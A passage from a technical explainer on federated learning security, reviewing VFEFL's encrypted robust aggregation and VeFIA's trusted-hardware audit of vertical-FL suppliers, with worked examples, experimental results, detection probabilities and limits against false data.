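The weight prevents a client from gaining influence by sending larger numbers. In the earlier FLTrust example, the server had (1, 0) and client B sent (6, 8). B's weight is 6/100 = 0.06, so it adds (0.36, 0.48) to the sum. If B sent (60, 80) instead, its weight would fall to 0.006 and it would add the same amount. Client C, which sent (−10, 0), has a weight of 0.

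Encryption also creates a new way to sabotage training, because a client could send a faulty key share to stop the server from decrypting anyone's contribution. VFEFL's proofs let the server identify the client that did this, and a malicious client can't make an honest one appear responsible.

The server learns every client's $y_i$ as well as the weighted sum. Cai and colleagues argue that $y_i$, a single number, is too little information to reconstruct a client's model. But if only one client had a positive weight, the server could divide the sum by that weight and obtain the client's whole model. The weights are also poor evidence of malice. Client A, which sent (0.8, 0.6) in the same example, has a weight of 0.8 compared with B's 0.06, mainly because B's numbers are larger. A weight of 0 is more informative, because it means the client's model doesn't point in the same general direction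 as the baseline.

VFEFL requires at least two honest clients and a server that has clean data and follows the procedure, even if it also tries to infer information about the clients' data. It does not require a second server or a trusted third party.

A valid proof doesn't show that the client trained anything. A free-rider could encrypt the baseline model it had just received and get a weight of 1. The rule may also have a more serious problem, because Cai and colleagues define it for whole models, whereas FLTrust compares updates. Suppose the global model is (10, 10), honest training moves it to (10.1, 10), and a malicious client moves it to (9.9, 10). If the baseline is also (10.1, 10), the honest client's weight is 1.00 and the malicious client's is 1.01. The two models point in almost the same direction because both consist mostly of the old global model.

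### Robustness and running time of VFEFL

Most of the attacks in Cai and colleagues' experiments change the model much more than this. When 20% of clients sent random models, VFEFL's accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. VFEFL also stayed accurate when the attackers optimised their models against the aggregation rule. It stayed accurate when they multiplied their random models by the number of clients, an attack that defeated the three methods it was compared with. When 10% of clients flipped their labels, VFEFL kept the attack success rate low on all three image datasets, although it took about 20 rounds to reach satisfactory accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experiments did not include backdoors with triggers.

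The mathematical guarantee adds little to these results. Under assumptions similar to FLTrust's, it limits the final model's distance from the best possible model to twice the norm of the best model's weight vector. A model whose weights are all zero is only half that distance away, so it would also meet the limit.

The cryptography is slow. In one round on MNIST, using a laptop processor, a client needed 99 seconds to train its model and 88 seconds to encrypt it and prove its weight. The server then needed about 10 minutes to check the proofs and 17 minutes to decrypt and combine the models. In a separate test, checking one client's encrypted model took 1.18 seconds for 1,000 weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a million weights would take about 20 minutes per client. A few hospitals training a small model might accept these delays, but they would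 be impractical for millions of phones.

### Auditing a supplier's computation

In vertical federated learning, the active party can usually read the embeddings it receives (PVF-FD is an exception because it encrypts them), but it can't see how the supplier computed them. Huang shows the danger with an attack called VeFIT, in which the supplier trains honestly, then alters its data and bottom model at inference so that its embeddings still look ordinary but lead to wrong predictions. When the supplier did this for every record, accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points on four datasets.

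Huang tested three existing detectors that look for anomalies in embeddings, including VFLIP. When half of the inferences were tampered with, the detectors caught 29% of the tampered ones on average, and only about half of their flags were correct, no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VFLIP, because its vote needs more than the two parties in this test.

VeFIA, Huang's defence, repeats some of the supplier's calculations in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The insurer can check remotely that the right program is running there.

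1. Before the parties match their customers, the protected area on the wearable maker's machine calculates a hash of its data. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. After training, the insurer tests the bottom model on some customers with known labels. If the accuracy is good enough, the protected area stores a hash of the model as well.
3. At inference, the wearable maker computes all the embeddings on its normal hardware. Meanwhile, the insurer secretly sends the protected area a random sample of the same customers' identifiers.
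4. The protected area checks that the data and model still match their hashes, and runs the first layer of the bottom model for the sampled customers. A coordinator, typically a cloud service that also joins the parties' embeddings, runs the remaining layers.
5. The insurer compares the results with the embeddings that the wearable maker sent. If they differ, somebody has tampered with the computation.

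The calculation is split because protected hardware is slow. Keeping the first layer inside that hardware prevents the coordinator from seeing the raw data, and noise learned during training makes the data harder to reconstruct from the layer's output. This protection reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The audit works with a single supplier and shows which supplier's computation was wrong, unlike a vote among parties. One mismatch is much stronger evidence than one unusual embedding. Rounding differences between processors could cause a false mismatch, but Huang found none in the tests.

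### How many inferences should the insurer audit?

If a share $p$ of inferences is tampered with and the insurer audits $k$ at random, the probability of catching at least one is approximately

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 100 audits, the chance of catching the supplier is $1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$ if it tampers with 5% of inferences, but only $1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%$ if it tampers with 1%. To reach 99.99%, the insurer would need 180 audits at 5% tampering and 917 at 1%. These audits can accumulate over time. If the insurer audited 100 inferences a day, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching a supplier that tampered with 1% of them every day within a week.

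Rare tampering is much harder to catch. If the supplier took bribes from ten of 10,000 applicants, 100 audits would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those ten.

VeFIA chooses the sample size so that the audit finishes at about the same time as the ordinary computation. The share that can be audited in that time therefore depends on how much computation the bottom model requires. The last column below gives the amount of tampering at which the exact sampling formula yields a 99.99% chance of detection.

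| Dataset | Inferences | Share audited | Number audited | Tampering needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | About 7,560 | 0.11% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | About 67,550 | 0.011% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | About 74 | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | About 52 | 16.2% |

The advertised threshold of 5.4% is the average measured across these four very different cases. The formula gives an average of 7.0%. The measured threshold for CIFAR-10 was 11.2%, at which the formula gives 52 audits only a 99.8% chance of success. The measurements probably included too few trials to distinguish 99.8% from 99.99%. Both averages are far too pessimistic for an insurer with tabular data and too optimistic for one that uses images.

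The running times of the ordinary and audited computations differed by only 0.56% on average, so customers would hardly notice a delay. The insurer and its suppliers still have to pay for suitable processors and a coordinator. Huang considers zero-knowledge proofs too slow for this job, since a bank may have to approve or decline a card payment almost immediately.

The guarantee depends on the protected hardware being secure and the coordinator not colluding with the supplier. Huang leaves aside attacks that infer what the hardware is doing from external signs such as its timing. Such attacks could matter here, because a supplier that found out which customers the insurer was auditing could tamper with all the others. To reduce the dependence on one coordinator, Huang suggests having several repeat the calculation independently.

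### Correct computations on false data

False data from the supplier can pass all of VeFIA's checks. If the wearable maker invents step counts before the protected area calculates their hash, the data will match that hash at every audit. Huang argues that false data would make the trained model less accurate, so the insurer would refuse to use it. This is plausible if much of the data is false. But if the wearable maker improved the records of only ten friends among 20,000 customers, accuracy would barely change, and the friends could apply for insurance later.

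A fixed hash is also awkward for data that keeps changing. The wearable maker collects new step counts every day, so the protected area would need a new hash each time, and the supplier could change the data just before each one. The model's hash has a similar weakness. If the supplier planted a backdoor during training, an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal it, and the stored hash would match the backdoored model.

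VFEFL's proofs don't verify the training data either, since a client can train on false labels and then correctly encrypt the result. FedGT can sometimes detect false data by its effect on a group's model, but only if that effect shows up when the server tests the model on its own examples.

To check the data itself, the insurer needs evidence from outside the computation. It could compare a sample of records with another source, or require each device to sign its readings cryptographically when it takes them. Signing would prevent the wearable maker from inventing step counts centrally, but a signature would identify only the watch that recorded the steps, not the person wearing it.
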